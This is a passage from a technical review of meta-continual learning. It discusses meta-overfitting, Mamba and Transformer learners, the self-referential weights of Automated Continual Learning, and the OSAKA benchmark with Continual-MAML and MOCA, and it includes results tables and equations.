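On CIFAR-100, every meta-trained method was almost perfect on the classes used in meta-training and poor on new ones. A network trained from scratch on the hundred images of each test episode did at least as well as any of these methods. The network had the advantage of shuffled data, and its score is the best it reached at any point in training, but the other methods clearly gained little from meta-training on 60 classes.

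The Transformer's meta-overfitting gap is 83 points on CIFAR-100, 14 on Omniglot, 0.1 on CASIA and 0.9 on MS-Celeb-1M. Its error on new faces is 30%, but it is nearly as high on the faces used for meta-training, so the difficulty is distinguishing people using five tiny images of each, rather than generalising to new people.

The ranking also changes across datasets. GeMCL and Prototypical Networks are clearly ahead on the two small datasets, but the Transformer catches up on CASIA and wins on MS-Celeb-1M, where even its practice error is three points lower than GeMCL's. Comparing images with class averages is a good rule to build in when practice classes are scarce, but it seems to become a limitation when there are enough classes to learn a better rule. The reversal is even larger for linear attention, which is worse than OML on Omniglot but ten points better on MS-Celeb-1M.

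The number of classes probably matters more than the number of images, because CIFAR-100 had almost twice as many practice images as Omniglot and a much larger gap. But photographs are also harder than handwriting. Omniglot and CASIA are more alike, though CASIA has about 530 images of each character, compared with 20 in Omniglot. A better test would vary the number of classes within one dataset.

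Much of the overfitting seems to happen in the encoder. When Lee and colleagues replaced their small encoder with ResNet-18, a larger image network, the Transformer's error rose from 13.7% to 25.5% on Omniglot but hardly changed on CASIA. Zhao and Gong instead used a frozen encoder from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images from the web. The Transformer's error on new CIFAR-100 classes fell from 83% to 37%, and OML's fell from 90% to 36%. But CLIP's pretraining images probably included many such objects, so these classes were new only to the part of the learner trained on episodes.

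### Larger Transformers

Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the Transformer, from 2.4 million to 36 million parameters. As size increased, the error on 100-task CASIA episodes fell steadily from 1.5% to 0.8%, and results on the other 100-task problems also improved. They contrast this with ordinary continual learning, where a bigger model does not necessarily forget less. But their enlarged version of OML improved too, from 3.2% to 1.9% error on 20-task episodes. The two methods differed more clearly in the computation needed for training. At a similar size, OML processed 3.5 practice episodes per second on four graphics processors, while the Transformer processed about 200 per second on one.

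In a separate test, with questions about old tasks in the middle of the stream, both kinds of Transformer forgot much less than OML.

### Mamba on unfamiliar streams

Transformers collapsed on long streams of Chinese characters in the SB-MCL experiments, and they have a similar problem with photographs. Zhao and Gong trained standard and linear Transformers on streams of 20 ImageNet classes with five photographs per class. Both did much worse on streams of other lengths, even those with only ten classes, which should be easier. Unfamiliar labels can't explain this, because training drew label codes at random from a vocabulary of 200. On longer streams, the standard Transformer often spread its attention evenly or fixed it on certain positions, regardless of the images.

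Zhao and Gong replaced the Transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network with a memory of fixed size. For each input $z_t$, its memory and output are

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,z_t,\qquad u_t=C_t\,h_t+D\,z_t$$

where $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, $B_t$ what the network writes and $C_t$ what it reads. The network computes all three from the current input. In linear attention, by contrast, the old memory always stays in full.

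Mamba did better on ten classes than on 20, and its accuracy fell by only about 10% when the number of images per class rose from five to 50. More examples should have helped, so this is still a failure, though a much milder one than the Transformer's. After training on 100-task episodes, Mamba matched the Transformer with errors of 0.9% on CASIA and about 40% on faces, so a fixed-size memory need not reduce accuracy much. Mamba's memory took 1.1 MB at any episode length, while the Transformer's grew from 3.1 MB for 20 tasks to 15.6 MB for 100.

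Using the input to decide what to keep in memory seems to be important. RWKV-7 and Longhorn, two other recurrent networks whose updates depend on the input, had errors of about 31% on CIFAR-100 with CLIP features, slightly below Mamba's 33%. RWKV-4, which fades old memories at a rate that doesn't depend on the input, had an error of 47%.

Zhao and Gong tested domain generalisation with DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of objects in six styles. They trained the models on five styles and tested them on the sixth. With real photographs held out, all the sequence models had errors of 6 to 7%. With quick line drawings held out, the error was 44% for Mamba, 50% for the Transformer and 69% for the Linear Transformer. Random guessing would give an error of 95%, so much of the models' ability carried over even to drawings. But the frozen CLIP encoder probably accounts for much of this, and the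 test may have reused object classes from training, so only the style was certain to be new.

### A Transformer that outputs weight changes

Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting using Attention*, use a Transformer to update the weights of a separate classifier. The small update network of Vuorio and colleagues did this one weight at a time, but attention can take many weights into account together. For each batch, with five examples per class, the method

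1. computes the gradient for each weight, rescales it to an importance score between 0 and 1, keeps the top 60% of scores and sets the rest to zero;
2. gives the Transformer the weights, their scores and a summary of the task from a pretrained image encoder;
3. adds the Transformer's outputs to the weights;
4. takes a gradient step on the classifier's last layer and on the Transformer itself.

The outer loop then uses other examples from the same task to improve the starting values of the Transformer and the last layer. As in La-MAML, this happens on the real stream, without practice sequences. The method has no replay buffer and its loss doesn't penalise forgetting, so any protection has to come from leaving unimportant weights unchanged.

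Before each test, the model gets five labelled examples per class and adapts to them, even for old tasks. Backward transfer (BWT) therefore measures what it can recover after a reminder. Vettoruzzo and colleagues compared the method with MAML, which adapts all the weights by gradient descent:

| Stream | Accuracy, MAML | Accuracy, Transformer updates | BWT, MAML | BWT, Transformer updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
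| MNIST, 5 tasks of two digits | 86.1 | 92.8 | −14.3 | −6.7 |
| Rotated MNIST, 10 tasks | 65.7 | 62.1 | −19.5 | −1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks of five classes | 46.2 | 50.0 | −36.2 | −15.0 |

On rotated digits, the model with Transformer updates had less to forget because it learned each task less well. If these accuracies are averages at the end of the stream, its accuracy just after learning each task was about 64%, compared with 83% with MAML. Vettoruzzo and colleagues attribute the weaker learning to the small classifier. On the two-digit tasks, accuracy just after learning was about 98% with both methods, so the Transformer did reduce forgetting there.

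On tasks that had not yet appeared in the stream, the Transformer reached 90.4% on the two-digit version of MNIST, compared with 68.7% for La-MAML. But MAML reached 88.7% and was within a percentage point of the Transformer on the other two streams. Most of the advantage on new tasks therefore seems to come from being trained to adapt to a few examples, as MAML also is.

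## Automated Continual Learning: a network trained to change its own weights

The Transformers in the previous section mostly learn a stream without changing their weights, and they store what they learn in a separate memory. In Automated Continual Learning (ACL), the method of Irie and colleagues, the network stores what it learns in its own weight matrices. It changes these matrices as each example arrives, and the same matrices determine the next change. The outer loop trains their starting values. On a standard stream of digits, ACL beat all the other methods in the comparison, none of which had a replay buffer. But it did worse on longer streams and transferred unevenly to other kinds of images.

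### Correcting a stored value

Linear attention adds every new key and value into the same sums, which mixes old examples with new ones. A variant called DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already holds for a key, and then writes only a correction. If the memory is a matrix $W$, the update is

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top},\qquad \bar v_t=W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t)$$

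Here $\bar v_t$ is the value that the memory currently returns for the key $k_t$, $v_t$ is the value it should return, and $\sigma(\beta_t)$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The function $\phi$ makes the key's entries positive and makes them sum to 1. This update is called the delta rule. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that the update leaves the memory unchanged if the right value is already there, because the difference between $v_t$ and $\bar v_t$ is then zero. Plain addition would add the value a second time.

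For example, suppose $W$ has a single row $(1,\,0)$, the key is $(0.8,\,0.2)$, the target is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5. The memory returns 0.8 for this key, so the update adds $0.5\times(0.3-0.8)=-0.25$ times the key to the row. The new row is $(0.8,\,-0.05)$, which returns 0.63 for the same key, part of the way from 0.8 to the target.

The same update changes the response to any other input $u'$ by $\sigma(\beta_t)(v_t-\bar v_t)$ times the overlap $\phi(k_t)\cdot u'$. OML's last layer has a similar overlap factor, which is fixed by the frozen encoder. In this network, the key is generated by the network, which gives it some control over which other inputs the update affects.

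### The self-referential weight matrix

In DeltaNet, a second matrix generates the keys, values and learning rates, and this matrix stays fixed after training. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, merged the two. Their self-referential weight matrix takes an input $u_t$ and computes

$$[o_t,\,k_t,\,q_t,\,\beta_t]=W_{t-1}\,u_t$$

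$$v_t=W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t),\qquad \bar v_t=W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t)$$

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

The layer passes the output $o_t$ to the next layer and uses the key $k_t$, the query $q_t$ and the learning rate to change the matrix. The matrix's current response to $q_t$ is the target for $k_t$, so the update moves its response to $k_t$ a little closer to its response to $q_t$. The update changes every row, including those that generate later keys, queries and learning rates, so how the network learns from the fiftieth example can depend on the first 49. The starting matrix $W_0$ contains the layer's only trained parameters.

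In ACL, the inner loop for one labelled image goes like this:

1. A small convolutional encoder, fixed during the stream, turns the image into a list of features.
2. The network appends the label to the features and projects the result to $u_t$.
3. Two self-referential layers with 16 heads each process $u_t$, and every head updates its own matrix. (Each head uses four learning rates, one for each group of rows.)

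The network receives a test image with an "unknown" label and predicts the real one. If the heads share the 256 features evenly, their matrices hold about 27,000 numbers in total, however long the stream is. Unlike OML, the method doesn't require users to choose a step size for a new stream.

It is less clear how much the self-reference contributes. In the 2022 experiments, DeltaNet and the self-referential network performed about the same at learning five new Mini-ImageNet classes from five photographs each (62.7% and 61.4%), and at learning Omniglot characters at the start of a longer stream. When that stream switched to Mini-ImageNet, the self-referential network scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. The stream never returned to the characters, so the test did not measure forgetting. The ACL experiments do measure forgetting, but they only use the self-referential network, although the same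 loss could train any sequence model.

### A loss with three terms

Suppose a stream contains task A and then task B. Let $W_A$ be the network's weights after the examples of A, and $W_{A,B}$ its weights after both tasks. For a test image $x^A$ or $x^B$ with the correct label $y^A$ or $y^B$, the ACL loss is

$$-\log p(y^A\mid x^A;\,W_A)\;-\;\log p(y^B\mid x^B;\,W_{A,B})\;-\;\log p(y^A\mid x^A;\,W_{A,B})$$

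The first term rewards the network for learning A as soon as it has seen A's examples. The second rewards it for learning B with weights that A has already changed, so it also rewards using what the network learned from A (forward transfer). The third tests the network on A again after it has learned B. The network can lower this term by remembering A or by learning something from B that helps with A (positive backward transfer).

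With more tasks, the loss measures performance on every task so far at each task boundary. This gives $T(T+1)/2$ terms for $T$ tasks, or 15 for a five-task stream. Irie and colleagues consider this practical because a computer can process the test images in parallel, but they wonder whether long streams need all the terms. They also add a loss for predictions after only one example per class, which made meta-training more efficient.

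Each practice stream had two tasks of five classes, with 15 images per class, or 150 images in total. For one version of the model, the streams came from Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet. For another, they came from Mini-ImageNet and FC100, a version of CIFAR-100 for few-shot learning. The order of the two datasets alternated. The setting was domain-incremental, so both tasks used the same five labels. Label 3 might stand for a handwritten character in the first task and a dog in the second, and the network had to tell from the test image which meaning applied.

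### In-context catastrophic forgetting

To see what the third term does, Irie and colleagues also trained the network without it. The table shows accuracy on the first task in per cent, before and after the second task:

| First task → second task | Without the third term | With the third term |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot → Mini-ImageNet | 97.6 → 22.9 | 98.3 → 98.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet → Omniglot | 52.1 → 20.4 | 54.8 → 54.6 |
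| FC100 → Mini-ImageNet | 49.7 → 21.3 | 53.8 → 46.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet → FC100 | 55.1 → 21.7 | 59.9 → 53.0 |

Guessing among five classes is right 20% of the time, so without the third term the network lost nearly everything it had learned about the first task. Irie and colleagues call this in-context catastrophic forgetting. It happened because the outer loop had produced a learning rule that overwrites what the network learned from the first task when the second arrives, and not because of gradient descent, which was not used on the stream.

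In one meta-training run without the third term, the network became able to learn Omniglot tasks before Mini-ImageNet tasks. At that stage it still remembered the Omniglot tasks at the end of the stream, because it could not yet learn anything from Mini-ImageNet that would overwrite them. After about 2,800 training steps it began to learn Mini-ImageNet tasks too, and from then on its loss on earlier Omniglot tasks rose. Irie and colleagues suggest that a rule that ignores old tasks is easier to find than one that protects them. The first two terms of the loss do not favor either rule.

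Li and colleagues attribute forgetting within a prompt to attention averaging over all the tasks so far. That can't be the main cause here, because adding one term to the loss almost removed the forgetting without changing the architecture. But a similar effect may explain the results in the bottom half of the table, where FC100 and Mini-ImageNet both contain photographs. Even with the third loss term, accuracy on the first task fell by about seven points, and accuracy on the second was 2.5 to 4.4 points lower than without the term. Irie and colleagues point out that two similar tasks with shared labels are inherently confusing, because a test image may resemble classes from both.

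The protection carried over to datasets that were absent from meta-training. When the Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet model learned five MNIST digits and then five CIFAR-10 classes, its accuracy on the digits rose from 75.4% to 81.5%. Without the third term it fell from 71.1% to 43.7%. In the opposite order, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 52% with the term and dropped to 25% without it. (Li and colleagues measure forgetting by the squared change in a prediction, so by their definition even an improvement like the one on MNIST would count as forgetting.)

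A new dataset isn't necessarily harder than new classes from a dataset used in meta-training. The model did much better on MNIST, which was not used in meta-training, than on new classes from Mini-ImageNet.

### The Split-MNIST comparison

The main comparison uses the five tasks of two digits from the first section. The two-task version has only the first four digits. The results for hand-designed methods come mostly from an earlier benchmark study. For OML and GeMCL, Irie and colleagues ran the published models, which had practised on Omniglot. No method has a replay buffer. Accuracy in per cent:

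| Method | Domain-incremental, 5 tasks | Class-incremental, 2 tasks | Class-incremental, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.5 |
| Adam (adaptive step sizes) | 55.2 | 49.7 | 19.7 |
| Adam with a penalty on large weights | 66.0 | 51.8 | 22.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58.9 | 49.7 | 19.8 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 57.3 | 49.7 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 64.8 | 49.4 | 19.7 |
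| Memory aware synapses | 68.6 | 49.6 | 19.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 71.0 | – | 24.2 |
| OML, tuned step size | 69.9 | 46.6 | 24.9 |
| OML, tuned step size and number of steps | 73.6 | 62.1 | 34.2 |
| GeMCL | 63.8 | 91.2 | 79.0 |
| ACL, as first trained | 72.2 | 71.5 | – |
| ACL, after five-task practice | 84.5 | 96.0 | 84.3 |

The model was initially trained on Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet, with two tasks per stream. In the domain-incremental test, where chance accuracy is 50%, it scored 72.2%, close to the best hand-designed method and to OML with extra tuning. That is quite good given that the model had no tuning, the data was new, and there were more than twice as many tasks as in training.

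It also worked in a new setting. All its practice streams were domain-incremental, but it scored 71.5% in the two-task class-incremental test. The hand-designed methods scored about 50%, roughly what a learner gets if it knows only the latest task, and GeMCL scored 91.2%. The ACL model couldn't be tested on all ten digits because it has only five outputs.

Irie and colleagues then continued meta-training with streams of five Omniglot tasks and the 15-term version of the loss. This raised domain-incremental accuracy to 84.5%, and the resulting models led in all three columns. These models needed only 15 images of each digit, but they had also been trained on a large collection of handwriting, whereas the hand-designed methods started with untrained networks. The replay network in the first section, which stored 100 images per class, still had higher accuracy in both settings.

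GeMCL scored about the same as plain gradient descent in the domain-incremental column. It did no better on new Omniglot characters in the same setting (64.6% against ACL's 92.3%), so the unfamiliar digits don't explain the result. Its single Gaussian per label doesn't suit this setting. In the class-incremental setting, the two methods were about equal on Omniglot (97.4% for GeMCL, 96.8% for ACL), so ACL's five-point lead on MNIST appears only with the new dataset. That lead may partly reflect how Irie and colleagues selected their model.

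### Longer streams

The five-task model's accuracy fell on longer domain-incremental streams of new Omniglot characters, from 92.3% with five tasks to 82.0% with ten and 67.6% with 20.

One possible reason is that the network's memory was nearly full. By a rough calculation, if it knew some tasks perfectly and guessed on the rest with 50% accuracy, the three accuracies correspond to 4.2, 6.4 and 7.0 known tasks, so going from ten tasks to 20 added very little to what it knew at the end. Irie and colleagues don't report accuracy on early and late tasks separately, so it isn't clear whether the network forgot the early ones or failed to learn the late ones.

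More examples per class can also hurt. On the five-task class-incremental digits, a model meta-trained with five images per class scored 74.6% when given five images of each digit, but 65.5% when given 15. In the other two Split-MNIST tests, the extra images made almost no difference. A model meta-trained with 15 images per class did better in both cases, scoring 76.7% with five images and 84.3% with 15. GeMCL was meta-trained with five and still improved from 71.7% to 79.0% with the extra images, although its developers had selected the model using 15.

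Self-modifying networks don't always have this problem. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, trained a network that changes some of its weights by

$$P_{t+1}=\lambda P_t+\eta\,m_t\,h_i\,h_{i-1}^{\top}$$

where $h_{i-1}$ and $h_i$ are the activities of two neighbouring layers, and $m_t$ is a number from a small control network that sets how strongly the current example changes the weights. The network's task was to learn a hidden ranking from neighbouring pairs (A beats B, B beats C) and then to judge pairs it had not seen, such as B and D. It practised with eight items and still worked with 20 or more. OML and ANML generalised to longer rankings less well or not at all.

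Levine and colleagues worked out how a stripped-down version of their network solves the ranking task. It keeps one number per item, adjusts the numbers of the two items it has just seen, and compares items by subtracting their numbers. This procedure doesn't depend on the number of items. The items were also random vectors with 100 entries, which overlap little, so learning about one item hardly affects the others. ACL's images are much less cleanly separated, and Irie and colleagues found its learned rule very hard to interpret. Inspecting the whole rule means following 128 matrices as they change over the stream.

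### Four tasks from three datasets

A harder test combined different kinds of data in one stream. The network learned the digits 0 to 4, then five classes of CIFAR-10, then the digits 5 to 9, and finally five kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. All four tasks shared the same five labels. One ACL model had practised on streams of two tasks and another on streams of three. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent just after the network had learned the task, then at the end of the stream:

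| Task, in order | Two-task practice, no terms for earlier tasks | Two-task practice | Three-task practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0–4 | 71.1 → 24.6 | 75.4 → 64.3 | 89.7 → 78.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.4 → 20.6 | 50.8 → 47.5 | 52.9 → 49.2 |
| MNIST 5–9 | 56.5 → 38.5 | 33.7 → 32.7 | 44.3 → 45.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 36.1 | 31.2 | 30.1 |
| Average at the end | 30.0 | 43.9 | 50.9 |

Backward transfer is −31 points in the first column, −5 in the second and −4 in the third. The two ACL models therefore forgot little, even on a stream longer than any they had been trained on. Their averages are low mainly because they learned the later tasks badly. They reached 55% and 59% on the clothing task when it was the only task, but only about 30% when it came fourth. On MNIST 5–9, the two-task model without terms for earlier tasks scored 56.5% just after learning, against 33.7% for the other two-task model.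 ACL's rule seems to protect old knowledge partly by learning less from new examples.

The model with three-task practice did seven points better at the end than the two-task model, but it had practised on a third dataset, FC100, as well as on longer streams. It was already better at single tasks, averaging 70.1% when it learned each of the four tasks separately, compared with 61.2% for the two-task model. Over the whole stream, the two models kept almost the same share of their single-task accuracy, 73% and 72%. The longer streams may have helped, but the extra data could explain the whole improvement. Training a model on three-task streams from the original two datasets would separate the two effects.

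### Selecting a model with MNIST images

A network changes throughout meta-training, so researchers save many versions and pick one by its accuracy on a validation set. For the model as first trained, Irie and colleagues used validation classes from Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet. For the one that reached 84.5% on Split-MNIST, they used 5,000 MNIST images set aside from the training data. The network wasn't trained on these images, but selecting with them favoured a version that happened to work well on MNIST. Researchers would have no such images if they didn't know in advance what kind of data the network would face.

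They tested how much this matters by repeating the further meta-training with different datasets and validation images. The tests are all domain-incremental, with five tasks of two classes, so a guess is right half the time. Accuracy in per cent (the 84.5% model appears here with 84.3%):

| Further practice on | Images used for selection | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as first trained) | Omniglot, Mini-ImageNet | 72.2 | 75.6 | 65.3 |
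| Omniglot | MNIST | 84.3 | 78.1 | 55.8 |
| Omniglot | Fashion-MNIST | 81.6 | 90.4 | 59.5 |
| Omniglot | CIFAR-10 | 75.2 | 78.2 | 63.4 |
| Omniglot, Mini-ImageNet | MNIST | 76.6 | 85.3 | 66.2 |
| Omniglot, Mini-ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 73.2 | 89.9 | 66.6 |
| Omniglot, Mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 88.1 | 68.6 |

The model that scores best on MNIST scores worst on CIFAR-10, at 55.8%. This is not far above guessing and almost ten points below the model without further training. Most of the drop comes from using MNIST images to select the model, since selecting with CIFAR-10 images instead brings accuracy back to 63.4%. The rest probably comes from doing the further training on handwriting alone. When that training included Mini-ImageNet, even the model selected with MNIST images scored 66.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the model without further training.

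For an estimate of how ACL does on new kinds of data, the rows where the selection images and the test images come from different datasets are fairer. On MNIST, those rows range from 73.2% to 81.6%. Every one of them is above the untuned model's 72.2%, so practice with five tasks does seem to help with other data. But the gain is smaller than the 12 points in the headline comparison, and three of the four scores are within three points of OML's 73.6%. (OML's tuning also used MNIST validation images.)

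### Pretrained features and proposed remedies

ACL's image encoder is small, so a better one might solve some of these problems. Irie and colleagues replaced it with a frozen vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained the self-referential layers on top of it, using five-task streams from Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet. They tested on class-incremental streams of five tasks with only two classes each.

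The new model reached 68.3% on classes from CIFAR-100 and 61.5% on a stream of five datasets. Methods that learn prompts for a pretrained model had scored between 81% and 88% on the original versions of these benchmarks, which have ten classes in every task.

Forgetting accounts for only part of this gap. The model did badly on some tasks even when it learned them alone and chose between only two classes. Its accuracy was 98.9% on MNIST and 91.3% on CIFAR-10, but 66.1% on photographs of house numbers, 76.3% on letters in unusual fonts, and 67.6% on one of the five CIFAR-100 tasks. Good features and training on two datasets were not enough to produce a rule that can learn every pair of classes.

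Irie and colleagues therefore propose using many more kinds of data for meta-training and validation. To handle longer streams, they suggest practising with more tasks and carrying the network's weights over from one training batch to the next, so that a practice stream can continue indefinitely. This has worked for related networks in language modelling, but they didn't try it with ACL. They also expect trouble with tasks that have many classes, because the practice streams would become very long.

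The fixed encoder is another limitation. Irie and colleagues wrote a vision network in which every linear layer modifies itself, but it was too slow for experiments. *VisionHOPE* (2026) has since brought self-referential updates into standard vision networks. Unconstrained updates were unstable, so the method has to control their step size.

That work adapts part of Hope, a language model from *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) that builds on the same self-referential idea. Hope has separate memories for generating keys, values, learning rates and rates of forgetting, and each memory produces its own training targets. It also has blocks that update at different speeds, so slow blocks can keep knowledge that fast ones have overwritten.

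Irie and colleagues speculate that language models may not need an explicit ACL loss because ordinary text already contains something like it. Predicting the next word sometimes requires information from much earlier in a document, after the subject has changed. They also argue that an ideal ACL model would keep improving its learning rule during the test stream, which would make meta-training and meta-testing less distinct.

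## OSAKA: a test stream with tasks from outside the training distribution

Most of the tests so far fix the learning rule before the stream starts and count only accuracy at the end, so they can't reward a learner for improving its rule during the stream. In *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)*, Caccia, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) proposed a test closer to deployment, such as that of a robot that trains in a factory and then works in people's homes. After pretraining, the model faces a long stream in which tasks change without notice and about half of them are of a kind that pretraining did not include. The model may change any of its weights during the stream, and its score is its accuracy over the whole stream.

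### The stream, step by step

1. Pretrain the model on tasks from one dataset.
2. At each step of deployment, keep the current task with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise switch. The stream spends half its time on the pretraining dataset and a quarter on each of two unfamiliar kinds of task.
3. Show the model a small batch of images. Its predictions count towards the score.
4. Reveal the correct labels, and let the model update itself in any way it likes.
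5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the stream has run for 10,000 steps, then average the accuracy over all predictions.

Caccia and colleagues used $\alpha=0.98$ and $\alpha=0.90$, so a task lasts 50 steps on average in one version and 10 in the other. The meaning of a label depends on the task, and the model has to infer from the revealed labels that the task has changed, so it can only guess on the first batch after a switch. With ten classes and 10-step tasks, a learner that got everything else right would score about 91%.

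There are three such streams. The first uses 1,000 Omniglot characters for pretraining and adds MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at deployment. Each task has ten classes with one image per class. The second uses Synbols, a generator of character images, with four classes per task. Deployment adds a new alphabet and font classification, where the model sees the same kind of images as in pretraining but has to identify the font instead of the character. The third divides photographs from Tiered-ImageNet by broad category. Deployment adds two groups, but only one is really unfamiliar, so that group makes up half of the stream. This stream is twice as long as the other two.

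Old tasks can return, but usually only the kind of data is the same. The same ten Omniglot characters will almost never come up together again, so this is a weaker test of memory than repeating the exact tasks would be.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The comparison includes ordinary training with Adam, either from scratch or after pretraining. Bayesian gradient descent (BGD) is a hand-designed continual learning method that tracks how uncertain each weight is and lets uncertain weights change more. MAML adapts a copy of its pretrained starting weights to the latest batch and uses the copy to predict the next one. MetaBGD combines BGD with MAML and represents continual meta-learning. ANIL works like MAML but adapts only the last layer. Caccia and colleagues chose ANIL to represent meta-continual learning because its features stay fixed, and did not run OML or ANML.

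The table shows accuracy in per cent with 10-step tasks. Guessing would give 10% in the first three columns and 25% in the others.

| Method | Omniglot (familiar) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Old alphabets (familiar) | New alphabet | Fonts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no pretraining | 26.6 | 20.0 | 22.1 | 28.3 | 26.3 | 26.9 |
| Adam after pretraining | 25.5 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
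| BGD | 72.8 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 30.3 |
| MetaBGD | 83.1 | 71.7 | 61.5 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 47.8 |
| MAML | 88.8 | 68.1 | 56.2 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 40.4 |
| ANIL | 88.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 35.1 |
| Continual-MAML, no pretraining | 87.8 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 49.3 |

MAML and ANIL score close to the maximum on familiar data but drop sharply on unfamiliar data. On fonts, ANIL is only ten points better than guessing. Continual-MAML, which Caccia and colleagues propose, keeps training its starting weights during the stream. Without pretraining, it beats pretrained MAML by 16 points on MNIST.

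Caccia and colleagues conclude that current meta-continual learning can't be applied to real scenarios, because fixed features prevent a learner from learning anything too different from its pretraining data. The results support the point about fixed features, and OML's poor transfer from Omniglot to MNIST is consistent with it. But ANIL is a questionable stand-in for methods like OML. It trains on separate tasks rather than sequences, and each of its predictions depends on a single batch, so it accumulates nothing over the stream. OML's prediction layers would keep learning throughout, which might help, or might hurt when the labels change meaning, and this experiment can't show which. ANIL also beat MAML on the new alphabet, so fixed features were not always a handicap.

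Besides adapting every layer or only the last one, a method can learn which individual weights to adapt. In *Learning where to learn* (von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the outer loop learns which weights the inner loop may change. On Mini-ImageNet, this froze much of the early layers and less of the later ones. The technique also improved the online version of MAML from the OSAKA experiments.

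### How Continual-MAML detects a change

Continual-MAML keeps two sets of weights: starting weights $\phi$, which change slowly, and current weights $\theta$, which it uses for predictions.

```
given: starting weights φ, current weights θ, empty buffer B
for each batch b:
    predict b with θ, then see the labels
    old ← loss(b; θ)
    new ← loss(b; φ after a gradient step on b)
    if old − new < γ:                      (same task)
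        θ ← θ after a gradient step on b
        add b to B
    else:                                  (new task)
        adapt a copy of φ to some examples from B
        L ← loss of that copy on other examples from B
        φ ← φ − η · g(L) · ∂L/∂φ
        empty B
        θ ← φ after a gradient step on b
```

The method compares the loss of the current weights on the new batch with the loss of a fresh copy of $\phi$ that has trained on that batch. If the current weights' loss is higher by more than $\gamma$, the learner restarts from $\phi$. Suppose $\gamma=1$. In the middle of a task, the losses might be 0.1 for the current weights and 0.5 for the fresh copy, a difference of −0.4, so the learner continues with its current weights. After a switch, the losses might be 3.0 and 0.8, a difference of 2.2, so it restarts. Having trained on the batch gives the fresh copy an advantage, so $\gamma$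 has to be large enough to allow for that. With a well-chosen $\gamma$, the method detected nearly all the switches on Synbols with few false alarms.

The function $g$ controls how much the starting weights $\phi$ change after a task. It scales the update by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the loss on that task, so $\phi$ hardly changes if it already adapts well to that kind of task, and changes more if it adapts badly, since the task is then probably unfamiliar. Caccia and colleagues call this update modulation. Their other addition, the prolonged adaptation phase, continues training $\theta$ until a switch. Without these additions, the basic version starts again from $\phi$ at every batch and always updates $\phi$ at full strength.

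Their ablations show how much each part helps on unfamiliar tasks. Each row below the second adds one part to the row above it:

| Version | New alphabet, 50 steps | Fonts, 50 steps | Photos, 50 steps | New alphabet, 10 steps | Fonts, 10 steps | Photos, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML (fixed starting weights) | 65.7 | 37.9 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 58.0 |
| Basic Continual-MAML | 76.3 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 49.3 | 54.9 |
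| + pretraining | 78.2 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 75.0 | 53.8 | 58.6 |
| + update modulation | 75.5 | 59.5 | 67.4 | 74.4 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| + prolonged adaptation | 86.7 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 53.2 |

Updating the starting weights helps most on fonts, where pretrained Continual-MAML beats MAML by 23 points with long tasks and 13 with short ones. Prolonged adaptation adds 11 to 13 points on Synbols when tasks are long, because the learner can then use dozens of batches instead of one. Short tasks give the learner fewer batches to adapt on. On photographs, results with prolonged adaptation varied too much between runs to show whether it helps. Update modulation clearly helps only on photographs when tasks are long.

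Pretraining improves results on unfamiliar tasks by 4 to 12 points when the tasks are short. When tasks last 50 steps, it makes little difference or slightly hurts. So pretraining is useful mainly when the learner has little time to learn from the stream itself.

Caccia and colleagues chose step sizes and thresholds by running trial streams with the same datasets, including MNIST and the font tasks, so the unfamiliar data was also not completely new to the experiment. Every method got the same number of trials, which makes the comparison reasonably fair, but the scores are probably higher than they would be on data that nobody had anticipated.

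### Probabilities instead of a threshold

Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, handle unannounced switches without a threshold. Their method, MOCA, keeps a probability for every possible run length $r$, the number of recent examples that belong to the current task. For each $r$ it also keeps a version of the learner that has adapted to only the last $r$ examples. When a label $y_t$ arrives, run lengths whose learner predicted it well become more probable:

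$$b_t(r\mid x_t,y_t)\;\propto\;p\big(y_t\mid x_t,\ \text{learner}_r\big)\;b_t(r)$$

Before the next example, every run length grows by one with probability $1-h$ or drops to zero with probability $h$, the assumed rate of switching. MOCA predicts by averaging over all versions of the learner, weighting each by the probability of its run length.

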